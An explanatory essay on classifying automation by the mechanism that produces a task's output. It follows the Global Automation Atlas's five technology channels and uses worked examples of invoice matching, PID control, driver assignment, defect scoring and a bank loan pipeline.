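# Classifying automation by the mechanism that produces the output

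## What does it mean to classify automation by how the output is produced?

*Automation and Robots in Services* (Sostero, 2020), a survey for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, defines automation as machine input replacing human labour input in some types of tasks. Machines here include software, so a payroll program and a system that translates contracts fit the definition, as does a welding robot. To count these machines or forecast where they will spread, one needs a way to sort them. One can sort them by product, as vendors do, by the sector that uses them, or by mechanism, which is the process by which the machine produces the result the employer wants.

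Most of what follows uses one example. A shop orders 200 kettles, and the supplier's invoice arrives a few days after the kettles do. A clerk in the accounts office finds the order, checks that the supplier, quantity and price on the invoice match it, records the amount in the ledger and releases the payment. If the invoice bills for 220 kettles, the clerk sets it aside and asks why.

Processing an invoice is a task, which is a unit of work that ends in an identifiable output. The output here is an invoice that somebody has checked, recorded and paid. The task core is the essential output, or the part of the work that takes the most time. For an invoice, the core is matching it to the order and recording it, not opening the email or filing the copy. Suppose software does the job. It reads the order number, fetches the order, compares the two sets of figures and applies a prewritten rule (pay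 if the quantities match and the prices differ by less than one per cent, otherwise hold). The mechanism is this sequence of fixed steps under fixed rules.

### Why the unit is a task

Early research on wage inequality used a single production function for the whole economy, in which technology made skilled or unskilled workers more productive at everything they did. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) describes the task-based view, an alternative developed largely since the early 2000s. In this view, making anything requires many tasks, and each is assigned either to a group of workers or to capital, meaning equipment and software. Automation occurs when a task moves from workers to capital.

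In the simplest version, cost decides who gets the task. Say a clerk earns *w* an hour and gets through *a* invoices in that time, while a machine costs *r* an hour and gets through *b*. At equal quality the employer gives the task to the machine when

*r*/*b* < *w*/*a*.

The median hourly wage of American bookkeeping clerks was $24.36 in 2025. A clerk who earned that and handled twelve invoices an hour would cost the employer about $2.03 an invoice, so software that did the same work for less would save money. Where clerks earn a tenth as much, the software would have to cost less than about 20 cents an invoice. The same software, using the same mechanism, may therefore be worth buying in only one of the two places.

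The definition also excludes some technical progress. A better drill makes a worker faster, and a new inventory system may outperform the old one, but neither moves a task from labour to capital, and Acemoglu and colleagues count neither as automation. A shop that already pays its invoices by software does not automate the task again by buying a better program.

Restrepo (2024), in *Automation*, describes two opposing effects of moving tasks from workers to machines. Replacing labour with capital lowers costs, which raises productivity, but also takes employment opportunities away from the people who did the work. Using data on 500 groups of American workers from 1980 to 2016, Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that a group that lost 10% of its tasks to automation saw its wages fall by 12% relative to other groups, and its hours worked per person by 8.2%.

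A job would be too coarse a unit for this classification. In the US Labor Department's occupational database, O\*NET OnLine's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* lists 28 tasks for an occupation that includes accounts payable clerks. One is "Match order forms with invoices, and record the necessary information", which is close to the kettle example. Others are preparing trial balances, taking cash and cheques to the bank, and general office duties such as answering the telephone. A program that matches invoices does not automate those office duties. A machine is also a poor unit, because one computer or robot arm can serve many different tasks.

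The task-based view therefore supplies the unit, but it does not by itself give a reason to care about mechanism. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, office software and welding robots both count as automation because both take tasks away from labour. Whether it matters how the machine does the task is a separate empirical question.

### One task, described three ways

An economist who hears that the shop has automated its invoices will expect different things depending on how the change is described.

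The first way to describe the shop's automation is by the product it bought, "robotic process automation" (RPA). RPA uses software robots that operate other programs through the screen, with clicks and keystrokes, as a person would. *A framework to evaluate the viability of robotic process automation* (2020) found no well-accepted definition of the term, though some traits recur in the literature. The robots can log into several applications and carry data between them without a programming interface, the usual channel for passing data between systems, and some need little or no programming to set up. An economist can predict from this that a firm with old accounting software can keep it and start without waiting for a large computing project. Sales figures for the product would also give some idea of how fast it is spreading, but not of what buyers do with it. Sostero notes this gap for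 robots, where industry statistics give the number or value of machines sold but contain little about the businesses that use them.

Described by sector, the same change is automation of accounts payable (the office function that pays suppliers) in retail. This description helps the economist estimate how much is at stake, because employment statistics are published by occupation and industry and show how many people do such work and what they earn. For bookkeeping clerks in all American industries together, O\*NET OnLine gives 1,613,400 employees in 2024 and median annual pay of $50,670 in 2025, with employment projected to decline over the decade to 2034. Those numbers put a ceiling on the wages that any machine could save, and they would be the same whether the machine was a software robot or a mechanical arm.

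In a description by mechanism, software now executes predefined steps under explicit rules. From this, an economist can tell that the software needs data in a regular form and rules that somebody has written down, and that it will stop at cases the rules don't cover. *A Nascent Taxonomy of Machine Learning in Intelligent Robotic Process Automation* (2025) gives much the same limits for rule-based RPA, which it describes as suited to work where a person takes structured data out of one program, processes it by rule and types it into another, but able to miss exceptions when its designers have recorded only the normal process.

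*Automating the Audit of Electronic Invoices with a Software Robot* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot at the Chi Mei Medical Center in Taiwan that downloads electronic invoices from the national platform and compares them with the hospital's own records. Staff then only have to verify the mismatches. A reader who knew only the mechanism could have predicted this division of labour, and could predict the same one for payroll or the routing of insurance claims, which belong to other sectors and often run on other products. This is a single case, however, and the hospital was pleased with it.

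All three descriptions can be true of the same machine, but they support different predictions. The third, for example, is of little use for forecasting installation costs.

### The five mechanisms and the Global Automation Atlas

*Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) has the fullest scheme of this third kind, sorting automation into five mechanisms called technology channels. Two economists at Bocconi University and a researcher at Oxford first released the paper in May 2026 and revised it that October.

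- In physical execution, a machine moves or applies force to objects, materials or surroundings, as when a robot picks goods in a warehouse.
- In a rule-based workflow, software carries out predefined informational steps under explicit rules, as a payroll program does.
- In information transformation, a system extracts, translates, summarises or generates content that is itself the output, such as the translation of a contract.
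- In planning and control, a system chooses or updates a plan, route, schedule, allocation or control setting under objectives and constraints, as dispatch software does for delivery drivers.
- In inference or scoring, a system produces a label, score, detection or forecast that is itself the output, such as a warning that a part is defective.

The kettle invoice belongs to the second class. Garg and colleagues assign the class by the mechanism that produces the output, "not by tool names, upstream models, or sector labels". A learned model (a program fitted to data rather than written as instructions) can appear in any of the five classes, so artificial intelligence has no class of its own. The Atlas records separately, under "AI materiality", whether a learned model is necessary to the way the task is automated.

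The taxonomy was part of a wider study of how automation varies by country. Many earlier measures gave an occupation or a task one automation score and applied it unchanged across countries. Garg and colleagues suspected that this is misleading, since the same task may be ready for automation in one economy and not in another. They took 18,797 task statements from O\*NET and had a language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, judge each one separately for 124 countries, which account for about 99% of the world's population and output. They gave the model a short title for the task and the name of a country, and told it to consider ordinary workplaces there around 2026 rather than frontier firms or isolated pilots. This produced about 2.33 million labelled pairs of task and country.

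In the model's classification, 39.3% of those pairs have no mechanism that meaningfully reaches the task core. Physical execution accounts for 17.8%, rule-based workflow for 15.9%, information transformation for 14.8%, planning and control for 7.1% and inference or scoring for 5.1%. The common dictionary of tasks, O\*NET, makes the countries comparable, but the paper acknowledges that it describes American work and fits informal or locally organised work less well.

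### Exposure and labour margin

The mechanism is how a machine would do a task. The Atlas separately measures exposure, the extent to which available technology could credibly take over part of the task's labour, whether or not anyone has adopted it. Garg and colleagues use four levels. At level 0, there is no credible prospect of automation. At level 1, technology may help but does not materially reduce the human labour in the task core. At level 2, it could take over a nontrivial share of the core while people remain central, and at level 3, it could take over a large share or nearly all of it. Only levels 2 and 3 count as exposed, and 41.4% of the task-country pairs reach them.

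The judgement takes quality, reliability and cost into account, so the same task can be rated at different levels in different countries. The share of tasks rated as exposed ranges from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. In low-income economies, 43.2% of all task-country pairs would count as exposed under the American label but not under the local one. Bookkeeping and audit clerks average 2.91 on the scale in high-income countries and 1.85 in low-income ones, while surgeons average 1.04 and 0.24. The model's written explanations suggest a reason for these differences. For example, the model tends to rate the processing of vendor payments as more exposed where firms have codified their invoices and approvals. These explanations are a language model's account of its own labels, and Garg and colleagues treat them as hypotheses to test.

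Exposure in this sense means feasibility, and the Atlas does not measure adoption, employment or wages. What firms do can differ widely from what is feasible. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), which compares ways of measuring exposure to AI, points out that AI may go unused on a technically suitable task because people lack access to it, integration costs too much or demand is low. The kettle shop, for example, may still pay a clerk to match its invoices even if they are perfectly regular.

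The third measure, the labour margin, is whether automating the task would mainly replace workers, would mainly assist them, or could plausibly do either. Either is possible with the invoice. If the software pays every invoice that matches and the shop keeps one clerk out of four for the exceptions, automation has mainly replaced workers. If the software lays the order beside the invoice and marks the differences, and a clerk still decides each case, it has mainly assisted them. Garg and colleagues assign a margin only to exposed tasks. By their totals, automation would mainly replace workers in about 37% of the exposed pairs and mainly assist them in about 9%, while in about 54% both are plausible and neither clearly predominates. The size of that last group is a reason for caution about any forecast of job losses based on exposure alone.

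In the May version, Garg and colleagues judge exposure and margin separately from the mechanism because they are different empirical questions. The data support this. About 61% of the pairs have a mechanism but only 41% are exposed, so in roughly one pair in five a mechanism applies to the task but does no more than help. Occupations with similar exposure can also differ in margin, which is whether their tasks are mainly open to replacement or to assistance. Heavy-truck drivers and software developers have similar average exposure (1.36 and 1.26), but the Atlas marks 30% of the drivers' tasks as mainly open to replacement and 1% as mainly open to assistance, compared with 4% and 12% for the developers.

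Judging the mechanism separately from its effects on labour also avoids circular findings. If the classifier assumed that rule-based software replaces people and that learned models assist them, a later finding that the mechanisms affect labour differently would only reflect that assumption. The instructions are meant to prevent this by having the model decide the task core first, then the mechanism, exposure and margin, in that order, without inferring exposure or margin from the mechanism. The model is also instructed not to mark a task down because the technology is ordinary software, or up because it is AI. Still, one model writes all of these labels in a single reply, with the mechanism at the top, so their independence depends on how well it follows the instructions.

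## How does each of the five mechanisms produce an output?

Garg and colleagues define each of the five mechanisms in one sentence and leave out the steps between input and output. Those steps determine what a machine needs before it can start, how it tends to go wrong and what work it leaves for people.

### Physical execution

The output of physical execution is a change in the world, such as a finished weld or a kettle on a shelf. Some machines, like stamping presses, repeat a fixed motion. Those that have to be accurate in changing conditions usually rely on a feedback loop. A sensor measures the machine's position, a controller compares it with the target and calculates a correction, and an actuator (a motor or valve, for example) carries out the correction before the sensor measures again.

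The simplest controller makes the correction proportional to the error:

*u* = *K* × *e*

Here *e* is the distance still to go, *u* is the movement the controller commands and *K* is a number an engineer chooses. Suppose a gripper is 40 mm short of its target and *K* is 0.5. It moves 20 mm, then 10, then 5, and after seven rounds it is about 0.3 mm away. Each round multiplies the remaining error by 1 − *K*, so the choice of *K* determines whether the gripper settles on the target. If *K* is 1.5, the gripper overshoots, but by less each time. If *K* is 2.5, it ends up 60 mm past the target, then 90 mm short of it, and the swings keep growing.

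Real arms have weight and respond with a delay, so engineers often add two more terms:

*u* = *K*ₚ*e* + *K*ᵢ∫*e* d*t* + *K*d (d*e*/d*t*)

A PID controller combines a proportional, an integral and a derivative term. The integral term builds up for as long as an error persists, which corrects an arm that sags under a load. The derivative term depends on how fast the error is changing and damps overshoot. *Embodied Intelligence for Flexible Manufacturing* (2026), a survey of factory robotics, describes PID control as the most common method in industry, but weak for systems that are strongly nonlinear or have many variables that affect one another.

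Feedback corrects only the errors that the sensor registers. If a camera places everything 5 mm too far to the left, the loop reduces the measured error to zero but leaves the gripper 5 mm off. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case in an Amazon warehouse, where a robot pushes goods into crowded fabric shelves. The system underestimated the free space in a bin by 36 mm on average when it used only camera images. Adding readings from the arm as it pushed against the items reduced the average error to 0.15 mm. Individual estimates still varied widely, with a standard deviation of 34 mm, compared with 40 mm before.

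In 100,000 attempts, the robot put the item away properly 85.9% of the time. In another 9.3%, it failed but kept hold of the item, which could be tried again. The remaining 4.8% ended in a defect, usually something falling on the floor. Contact with other objects made the job much harder. The robot succeeded in 90.7% of attempts where there was free space, but in only 66.7% where it first had to sweep other items aside. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026), another survey, also notes that current systems can be too inaccurate at grasping and positioning objects for demanding settings.

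People still work alongside the robots at Amazon. One person checks incoming items for damage, keeps out items the robot cannot take, such as liquids, and feeds three robot cells. Hudson and colleagues designed the system for 80% of the warehouse's items, and human stowers handle the rest. In March 2025, the human stowers averaged 243 items an hour and the robots averaged 224.

### Rule-based workflow

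The output of a rule-based workflow is a correctly completed series of informational steps. Garg and colleagues call this "deterministic execution", meaning that the same input always leads to the same result. The workflow consists of states (the stages a case can reach), conditions (tests on the data) and transitions (moves to another state when a condition holds).

The kettle shop's software compared two documents, the order and the invoice. Many firms add the delivery note, so that they pay only for what arrived. Suppose the shop ordered 200 kettles at $25 each and uses these transitions:

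| Current state | Condition | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice received | No matching order | Held for a clerk |
| Invoice received | Order found, no delivery note yet | Waiting for goods |
| Invoice received, or waiting for goods | All three quantities agree, price within 1% of the order | Cleared |
| Invoice received, or waiting for goods | Delivery note present, but quantities differ or price is 1% or more out | Held for a clerk |
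| Cleared | Payment date reached | Paid |

An invoice for 200 kettles at $25.20 each is 0.8% over the agreed price of $25, so the software clears it and later pays $5,040. At $25.30 the price is 1.2% over, and a clerk has to check the invoice. An invoice for 220 kettles goes to the clerk whatever the price.

Real purchasing needs more rules than this. *BPI Challenge 2019*, a dataset from a paint and coatings company based in the Netherlands, covers 251,734 order items and has four kinds of flow. In one, an invoice may arrive before the goods. The system blocks it until the goods arrive, and then a person or a scheduled program removes the block. Other items need no delivery note. Rent is a single order item with twelve receipts and twelve invoices, each for a twelfth of the total, and an item for logistical services may have hundreds of receipts. The log includes 607 human users and 20 automated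 ones. These counts show that the process still involved many people, but not how much of the work each group did.

The typical error occurs when the software correctly follows a rule that does not fit the case. If the 200 kettles come in two vans, 120 in one and 80 in the other, a program that reads only the first delivery note will hold a valid invoice. Bad data causes the opposite mistake. If somebody at the warehouse signs for 200 kettles without counting and only 180 came, the software pays for all 200.

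Software robots that work through the screen can also fail when nothing about the invoices has changed. *SHIELDA* (2025), a paper on handling exceptions in automated workflows, notes that a moved button or a renamed form field is enough to make them fail, and that set-up costs, supervision and maintenance often undermine the promised benefits. People therefore still have to repair the workflow, as well as write its rules and handle the cases it holds back.

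### Information transformation

Here the employer wants the content itself. The machine turns one body of content into another, for example by transcribing a recording or translating a contract. This is difficult because the result has to preserve whatever matters in the source, and what matters depends on who will read it.

A template is the simplest *f*. To write to its supplier about the invoice for 220 kettles, the shop might use the template, "You billed us for [billed] kettles. We ordered [ordered]. Please credit us with [(billed − ordered) × price]." Filling the gaps with 220, 200 and $25 produces a request for a $500 credit. A template is reliable for the kind of case its writer had in mind. If the supplier had billed for 190 kettles, the same template would produce a request for a credit of minus $250.

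A language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text. It breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words). It calculates a probability for every possible next token based on its instructions, the source and what it has written so far, adds one of the likelier tokens, and repeats this until the text is complete. It can therefore do things a template can't, such as draft the letter from a rambling exchange of emails or translate the kettle's manual.

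That procedure doesn't guarantee that a number in the output matches the number in the source. Suppose the manual contains 30 figures for volumes, voltages and boiling times, and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all 30 are right is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%, so roughly one manual in four would contain a wrong figure. Such mistakes are easy to miss because the sentence around the figure still reads well. Omissions are even harder to catch because the reader would have to know what the source contained.

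Somebody therefore has to compare the result with the source, and for a translation that person must read both languages. A text can have many good summaries or translations, so the checker has no single correct answer to compare the result with, whereas the invoice software can compare quantities. Responsibility is another reason to keep a person in the task. In the explanations that Garg and colleagues collected from their model, software can do the computing and drafting for engineering calculations, but authority, liability and final approval limit how far it can replace the engineer.

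### Planning and control

A planning system starts with a goal and a set of limits, then finds a choice that does well on the goal within those limits.

Say three drivers, Ana, Ben and Carl, have to make three deliveries of kettles. The travel times in minutes are:

| | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 12 | 27 |
| Ben | 11 | 20 | 30 |
| Carl | 20 | 18 | 24 |

Let *c*ᵢⱼ be the time that driver *i* needs for job *j*, and let *x*ᵢⱼ be 1 if that driver gets that job and 0 if not. The problem is to minimise

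Σᵢ Σⱼ *c*ᵢⱼ *x*ᵢⱼ

on condition that every driver gets exactly one job and every job exactly one driver. With three drivers there are only six ways to do this. Listing the jobs in the order Ana, Ben, Carl, the totals are 54 minutes for 1-2-3, 58 for 1-3-2, 47 for 2-1-3, 62 for 2-3-1, 56 for 3-1-2 and 67 for 3-2-1. The best plan sends Ana to job 2, Ben to job 1 and Carl to job 3.

A dispatcher who always picked the shortest remaining trip would do worse. Ana would get job 1 (10 minutes) and Carl job 2 (18), leaving Ben a 30-minute trip, for a total of 58 minutes. Giving Ana a trip two minutes longer than her shortest one lowers the total because it frees job 1 for Ben.

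A new constraint or new information can change the best plan. If Ana's van is too small for job 2, the best remaining plan takes 54 minutes. If roadworks lengthen Ben's trip to job 1 from 11 minutes to 25, the old plan would take 61 minutes, and the software should switch to the 54-minute one. Ten drivers and ten jobs allow about 3.6 million plans, so real programs use methods that find the best one without listing them all. For harder problems, such as routing a whole fleet through a city, they often return a good plan without proving it is the best.

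The Amazon robot needs a planner too. At any moment up to 32 items are waiting and up to 52 bins are in reach, and the planner has to match an item with a bin and choose a way of inserting it, or else send the shelf away and wait about six seconds for another. One constraint is that heavy items must not go high up. Hudson and colleagues have the planner maximise the expected number of items stowed per hour. If the robot has stowed *N* items in time *T*, and an attempt has probability *p* of success and takes time *s* if it succeeds and *f* if it fails, the expected rate after the attempt is

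*p* × (*N* + 1)/(*T* + *s*) + (1 − *p*) × *N*/(*T* + *f*)

Suppose the robot has stowed 60 items in the past 900 seconds, a rate of 240 an hour. A rough calculation from the deployment's average success rates and timings, treating every failure as harmless, gives an expected rate of about 240.5 if the robot inserts an item into free space. Sweeping other items aside first gives 238.5, barely more than the 238.4 from sending the shelf away. The planner prefers free space because it gives the highest expected rate, so nobody had to write that preference in as a rule.

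When such a system goes wrong, it has usually found a good answer to a problem that was described incorrectly. The input may contain out-of-date travel times or omit the fact that Carl's shift ends at noon. People still have to state goals and limits, report changes and overrule plans that make no sense in practice. One example in the Atlas's explanations is staff scheduling, where software can replace much of the routine work of building a roster once somebody has codified availability, demand and constraints.

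### Inference or scoring

An inference system produces an assessment, which is an estimate of something nobody has yet observed directly. It makes the estimate by relating measurements of a case to what is known about similar cases.

Suppose a factory wants to know which of its kettles will leak. In its records, 50 of the 200 kettles with a gap of more than half a millimetre under the lid leaked, compared with 6 of the 3,000 with a narrower gap. The simplest estimate of the probability that a new kettle will leak is the proportion of similar past kettles that did, which is 25% if the gap is wide and 0.2% if it is narrow. A statistical model can estimate this probability from dozens of measurements, and a neural network can estimate it from the pixels of a photograph.

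Turning the number into a warning requires a threshold. If it costs $2 to check a kettle by hand and $30 to deal with a leaking one that reaches a customer, a check is worth making when 30*p* is more than 2, which means when *p* is above about 7%. The machine should therefore flag the kettles with wide gaps. Say it does so for the next 1,000 kettles, and the factory later finds out which ones leaked:

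| | Leaks | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Passed | 2 | 931 | 933 |

Engineers call this table a confusion matrix. The machine caught 18 of the 20 leaking kettles, or 90%, but only 27% of its warnings were right. It classified 94.9% of the kettles correctly, but a machine that never flagged anything would have scored 98%.

The two typical errors are missed defects and false alarms, and moving the threshold reduces one but increases the other. The share of warnings that are correct also depends on how common the defect is. If only 2 kettles in 1,000 leaked, and the machine caught leaking kettles and misflagged sound ones at the same rates as before, it would give about 52 warnings, fewer than two of them correct.

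The people who remain check the flagged cases and decide what to do about them. In food-safety monitoring and clinical referrals, according to the explanations that Garg and colleagues analysed, technology flags risks or screens cases and workers make the judgements. People also produce the known cases used to test a machine's estimates. For the Amazon robot, human observers labelled the outcome of all 100,000 attempts.

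### Executing a procedure or selecting one

Garg and colleagues tell the language model that labels the tasks that the "most important boundary" separates rule-based workflow from planning and control. A workflow executes a predefined procedure, while planning and control selects, updates or optimises a procedure, allocation, route, schedule or control action based on objectives and constraints.

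The invoice software and the program that assigns drivers differ in what people specified beforehand. Both follow steps that a programmer wrote, and both have alternatives, since the invoice software pays some invoices and holds others. For the invoices, somebody wrote down what to do under each condition, and the software only has to check which condition holds. For the drivers, somebody supplied a goal, some limits and a table of travel times, but not the assignments themselves. The program gave Ana job 2 after comparing possible plans.

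When Ben's trip to job 1 lengthened to 25 minutes, the best plan had Ana and Ben swap jobs, and the planner found it without new instructions. A workflow with the rule "Ben takes job 1" would have kept sending Ben until somebody rewrote the rule. A manager who dislikes what a workflow did can look for the rule responsible and change it. A bad plan has no such rule, so the manager has to look for a wrong travel time or a missing constraint.

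Some cases are hard to classify by this distinction. "Send the nearest free driver" is a predefined rule, yet it produces an allocation that changes with the distances. Under the instructions, the model begins from the output, which suggests planning and control. But Garg and colleagues give claims routing, in which software sends each insurance claim to the right desk, as an example of a rule-based workflow, and that also produces an allocation. The two classifications are consistent if claims are assigned by fixed category (motor claims to the motor desk) and drivers are assigned by comparing options against a goal. That reading is reasonable, but the definitions alone don't require it.

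A robot arm that moves kettles belongs under physical execution rather than planning and control, even though its PID controller computes a new control action many times a second. The employer is paying for the kettles to be moved and has no use for the motor settings themselves. Software that chooses a furnace's temperature and delivers that setting as its result would belong under planning and control.

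### Learned and non-learned versions

None of the five mechanisms requires a learned model, and each can use one.

| Mechanism | Without a learned model | With a learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Physical execution | An arm under PID control repeats a programmed path | A neural network trained on demonstrations directs the arm |
| Rule-based workflow | Software matches invoices that arrive as structured data | The same rules run on figures that a trained model reads from photographs |
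| Information transformation | A template produces the letter | A language model writes it |
| Planning and control | A program assigns drivers using a fixed table of travel times | A program assigns drivers using times that a trained model predicts |
| Inference or scoring | A fixed scorecard adds up points | A neural network estimates a probability |

Garg and colleagues define AI as trained systems that learn patterns from data and use them to produce outputs. Fixed rules, lookup tables, ordinary optimisation and standard machinery do not count, however sophisticated they are. The model must classify AI as not material to a task if, without the learned component, conventional software or machinery would still automate the task in essentially the same way. For example, a trained system that reads photographed invoices is material if a shop receives only photographs, but not if the same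 figures also arrive in a data file.

The Amazon planner shows that planning and control depends little on learning. Hudson and colleagues built two versions. The fixed version ranks the ways of inserting an item by their past success rates and puts the largest item into the smallest space that will hold it. The learned version uses decision trees, trained on earlier attempts, to predict the chance of success and the time needed for each combination of item, bin and movement. Both belong to the class because both select an action under constraints. In a randomised comparison at one robot cell, the fixed version averaged 307.6 items an hour over 695 shelf units and the learned version averaged 326 over 227, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = 0.008). However, the learned version needs new training data whenever the robot's movements change.

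Learned methods can be worse than older ones in some respects, such as speed. According to *LIBERO-Industry* (2026), a test suite for factory robots, conventional controllers run at 1,000 to 2,000 cycles a second and typically repeat a motion to within a fraction of a millimetre. World action models, a family of learned controllers with 14 billion parameters or more, run at three to seven cycles a second.

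For these reasons, the scheme does not rank automation from simple software up to AI, as some other schemes do. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), which scores companies on their progress with AI, gives a firm 1 point if its most complex automation is simple data entry and 3 if it automates structured rules, such as invoice matching. In neighbouring questions, it reserves the top score of 9 for processes that optimise themselves. In the Atlas, a firm that replaced its invoice rules with a better-performing learned system would not rank higher, and it would change class only if the output changed.

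Garg and colleagues find that learned models are central less often in rule-based workflows and physical execution than in the other three classes. AI's role also varies with a country's income, even where the leading mechanism is the same. Among billing and posting clerks, rule-based workflow leads at every income level, but AI is material to 10% of exposed tasks in low-income countries, 31% and 45% in the two middle-income groups, and 65% in high-income countries. Part of this increase may come from a change in which tasks count as exposed. The exposed share of the clerks' tasks rises from 69% in the poorest group to 95% in the richest, and some of the added tasks may be ones that only a learned model can handle.

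The paper's definitions are not quite consistent. Its methods section describes a rule-based workflow as running "without learning" and inference or scoring as the work of "statistical or learned models". Read strictly, this would exclude learned models from workflows and fixed scorecards from scoring. The instructions to the model allow both. Under them, a task stays in rule-based workflow even if a learned component materially contributes, and scoring by fixed rules and producing text from templates need not involve AI. The looser reading applies to the published numbers because the labels come from those instructions.

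### Is a fixed scorecard really different from a workflow?

Suppose the kettle shop scores each invoice for fraud risk. It adds 3 points if the supplier's bank details changed in the past month, 2 if the supplier is new and 1 if the amount is over $10,000, and it labels anything with 4 points or more as high risk. An invoice from a new supplier who has just changed banks gets at least 5. The score comes from arithmetic under explicit rules, so the same invoice always gets the same score. A payroll program works in much the same way.

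Garg and colleagues separate rule-based workflows from inference or scoring by their output. A task is a workflow if the employer wants the steps carried out correctly, and inference or scoring if the employer wants the assessment. *AI Assisted Workflow Optimization and Automation* (2026), a paper on automating compliance checks, describes a case that could fit either category. Software compares a name with a sanctions list and gets a similarity score of 0.86. The score is below the 0.90 threshold, so the system approves the case and files an audit record. The output is a completed approval, so the task is a workflow. If the software had passed the score to an analyst instead, the same comparison would have been scoring.

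The fraud scorecard does the same kind of arithmetic as payroll software, so one could object that a classification by mechanism shouldn't separate them. But they differ in what counts as a mistake. Payroll software is correct if it applied the pay rules correctly, which an auditor can check from the rules and the data alone. The scorecard can add up its points correctly and still be wrong about a supplier who turns out to be honest. To find its error rate, the shop needs to know what happened afterwards and draw up a confusion matrix like the one for leaking kettles. In that respect, a fixed scorecard is more like a neural network than like payroll software.

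This defence applies only to scores that stand for an uncertain fact. If a program labels every invoice over $10,000 as "large", no later event could show the label to be wrong, because the rule defines "large". Under the instructions, that program would count as scoring if the label were what the employer wanted. Treating it as a workflow would be more sensible, with inference or scoring kept for outputs that later events could show to be wrong.

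## Which mechanism counts when a system combines several?

Many systems use more than one mechanism. The Amazon robot, for instance, estimates free space and plans its next move before pushing anything onto a shelf. The Atlas gives each task only one class, so it needs rules for choosing among the mechanisms.

Suppose the kettle shop asks a bank for a loan of $30,000. The bank's software handles the application in six steps:

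1. *Document capture.* The software reads the shop's bank statements and tax return and turns them into figures.
2. *Completeness check.* It compares the file with a list of required documents and requests whatever is missing.
3. *Credit score.* A model estimates the probability that the shop will fail to repay, here 6%.
4. *Approval.* A rule approves loans with a probability below 5%, declines those above 15% and refers the rest to a loan officer.
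5. *Caseload allocation.* A program decides which officer gets which referred file.
6. *Payout.* Once an officer has approved the loan, the software transfers the money and records it.

Most of these steps have counterparts in the American task lists that the Atlas uses. Loan clerks verify applications and record applications and payments, according to O\*NET. O\*NET OnLine's *Loan Officers* includes approving loans "within specified limits" and referring the rest to management. Determining the degree of risk in lending is a separate task, listed in O\*NET OnLine's *Credit Analysts*.

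### The assignment procedure

Garg and colleagues give their language model a checklist with two questions: what is the output of the task core, and through what mechanism does automation reach it? The kind of output is a starting point for choosing among the five classes, based on their definitions. For example, a physical action suggests physical execution, and an assessment suggests inference or scoring.

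Payout is the easiest step to classify. The bank wants the money sent and the loan recorded, and software does both by following predefined steps, so payout is a rule-based workflow.

In practice, the first question settles most classifications. A neural network and a fixed scorecard work very differently, but both belong under inference or scoring because both produce a credit score. The second question matters mainly for allocations, which can come from a fixed rule or a planner. The scheme therefore classifies systems by their outputs more than the word "mechanism" suggests.

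### Ingredients that leave the class unchanged

The model must choose the mechanism by the output of the task core, "not by upstream ingredients inside a larger system". Four boundary rules apply this principle to common combinations of mechanisms.

A task that uses a forecast to produce a schedule still counts as planning and control, because its output is the schedule. Suppose the bank expects 300 applications on Monday and 180 on Tuesday, and a program uses these forecasts to set the loan officers' shifts. If the finance director wanted the forecast itself, to estimate next quarter's lending, producing it would be inference or scoring.

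A task stays in rule-based workflow if the software extracts text only to fill in or route a workflow. Document capture fits this class when the figures go straight into the bank's loan form and start the next step. If the software instead summarizes the shop's accounts for a loan officer to read, the summary is the output and the task is information transformation. The same program reading the same bank statement can therefore fall into either class, depending on what the bank does with the result. The boundary is a fine one, since Garg and colleagues also list "form extraction" as an example of information transformation.

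A task still counts as physical execution when the robot doing it uses vision. The Amazon robot uses cameras to estimate free space, but Amazon is paying for stowed goods. The exception is when the machine's assessment has become the core of the task. Suppose the shop offers its delivery van as security for a loan, and a camera on a moving arm circles the van and reports the dents. Although the arm moves, this task counts as inference or scoring because the bank wants the damage report.

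A language model that serves only as an interface doesn't change the class either. The bank might replace its web form with a chatbot that asks the shop's owner for the missing tax return. The list of required documents still determines what is missing, so the completeness check remains a rule-based workflow.

These rules keep the classes stable when a firm replaces one component with another. They also keep the artificial intelligence class from expanding to include the others. In the May version, Garg and colleagues object that researchers often treat AI as a separate channel of automation.

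If a case is still open, the model must classify it by the final output rather than the most technically sophisticated ingredient, based on "what employers are economically buying" when they automate the task in an ordinary workplace. A bank that installs a document reader so that clerks can stop typing in figures is buying a completed form, so document capture counts as a workflow.

### One credit model in three classes

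With that reading of document capture, the six steps come out as follows:

| Step | Output | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Document capture | A completed loan form | Rule-based workflow |
| Completeness check | A file checked against the list | Rule-based workflow |
| Credit score | A 6% probability of default | Inference or scoring |
| Approval | An application approved, declined or referred | Rule-based workflow |
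| Caseload allocation | An assignment of files to officers | Planning and control |
| Payout | A loan paid and recorded | Rule-based workflow |

The credit model matters to three of these steps, and each belongs to a different class. The score is the output when a credit analyst's task is to determine the risk of a loan, but it is only an input to a rule in the approval step. *Automation Subprocess*, a help page for credit-management software, describes such an arrangement, in which a scoring engine calculates a credit score and the workflow then applies a rule, such as assigning a credit limit of $100,000 to a score of 75. If data for the score are missing, the case goes to a credit analyst.

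Caseload allocation can use the score to predict how long each officer will need. Say Maya, a senior officer, needs 20 minutes for the shop's file and 30 for a riskier one, while Tom needs 25 and 60. The program gives the shop's file to Tom and the riskier one to Maya, which takes 55 minutes in total, instead of 80 the other way round. The bank gets an assignment chosen to meet a goal, so the task is planning and control.

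Applying this last label requires some knowledge of the software. ICE Mortgage Technology's *Precision at Scale* describes a mortgage lender, Emporium TPO, whose system sends each worker a list of tasks based on each loan's criteria, so that staff don't have to decide which loan to work on next. Such a list comes from a workflow if fixed priorities set the order, and from planning and control if the program compares possible orders against a goal, such as the shortest total wait. Workers would see the same kind of list in both cases.

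Since a score's class depends on how it is used, the size of a class is a poor guide to how widely firms use a technique. Inference or scoring accounts for 5.1% of the Atlas's task-country pairs, but this leaves out every approval, roster and robot movement that relies on a prediction. That share is therefore far too low as an estimate of how much work depends on predictive models.

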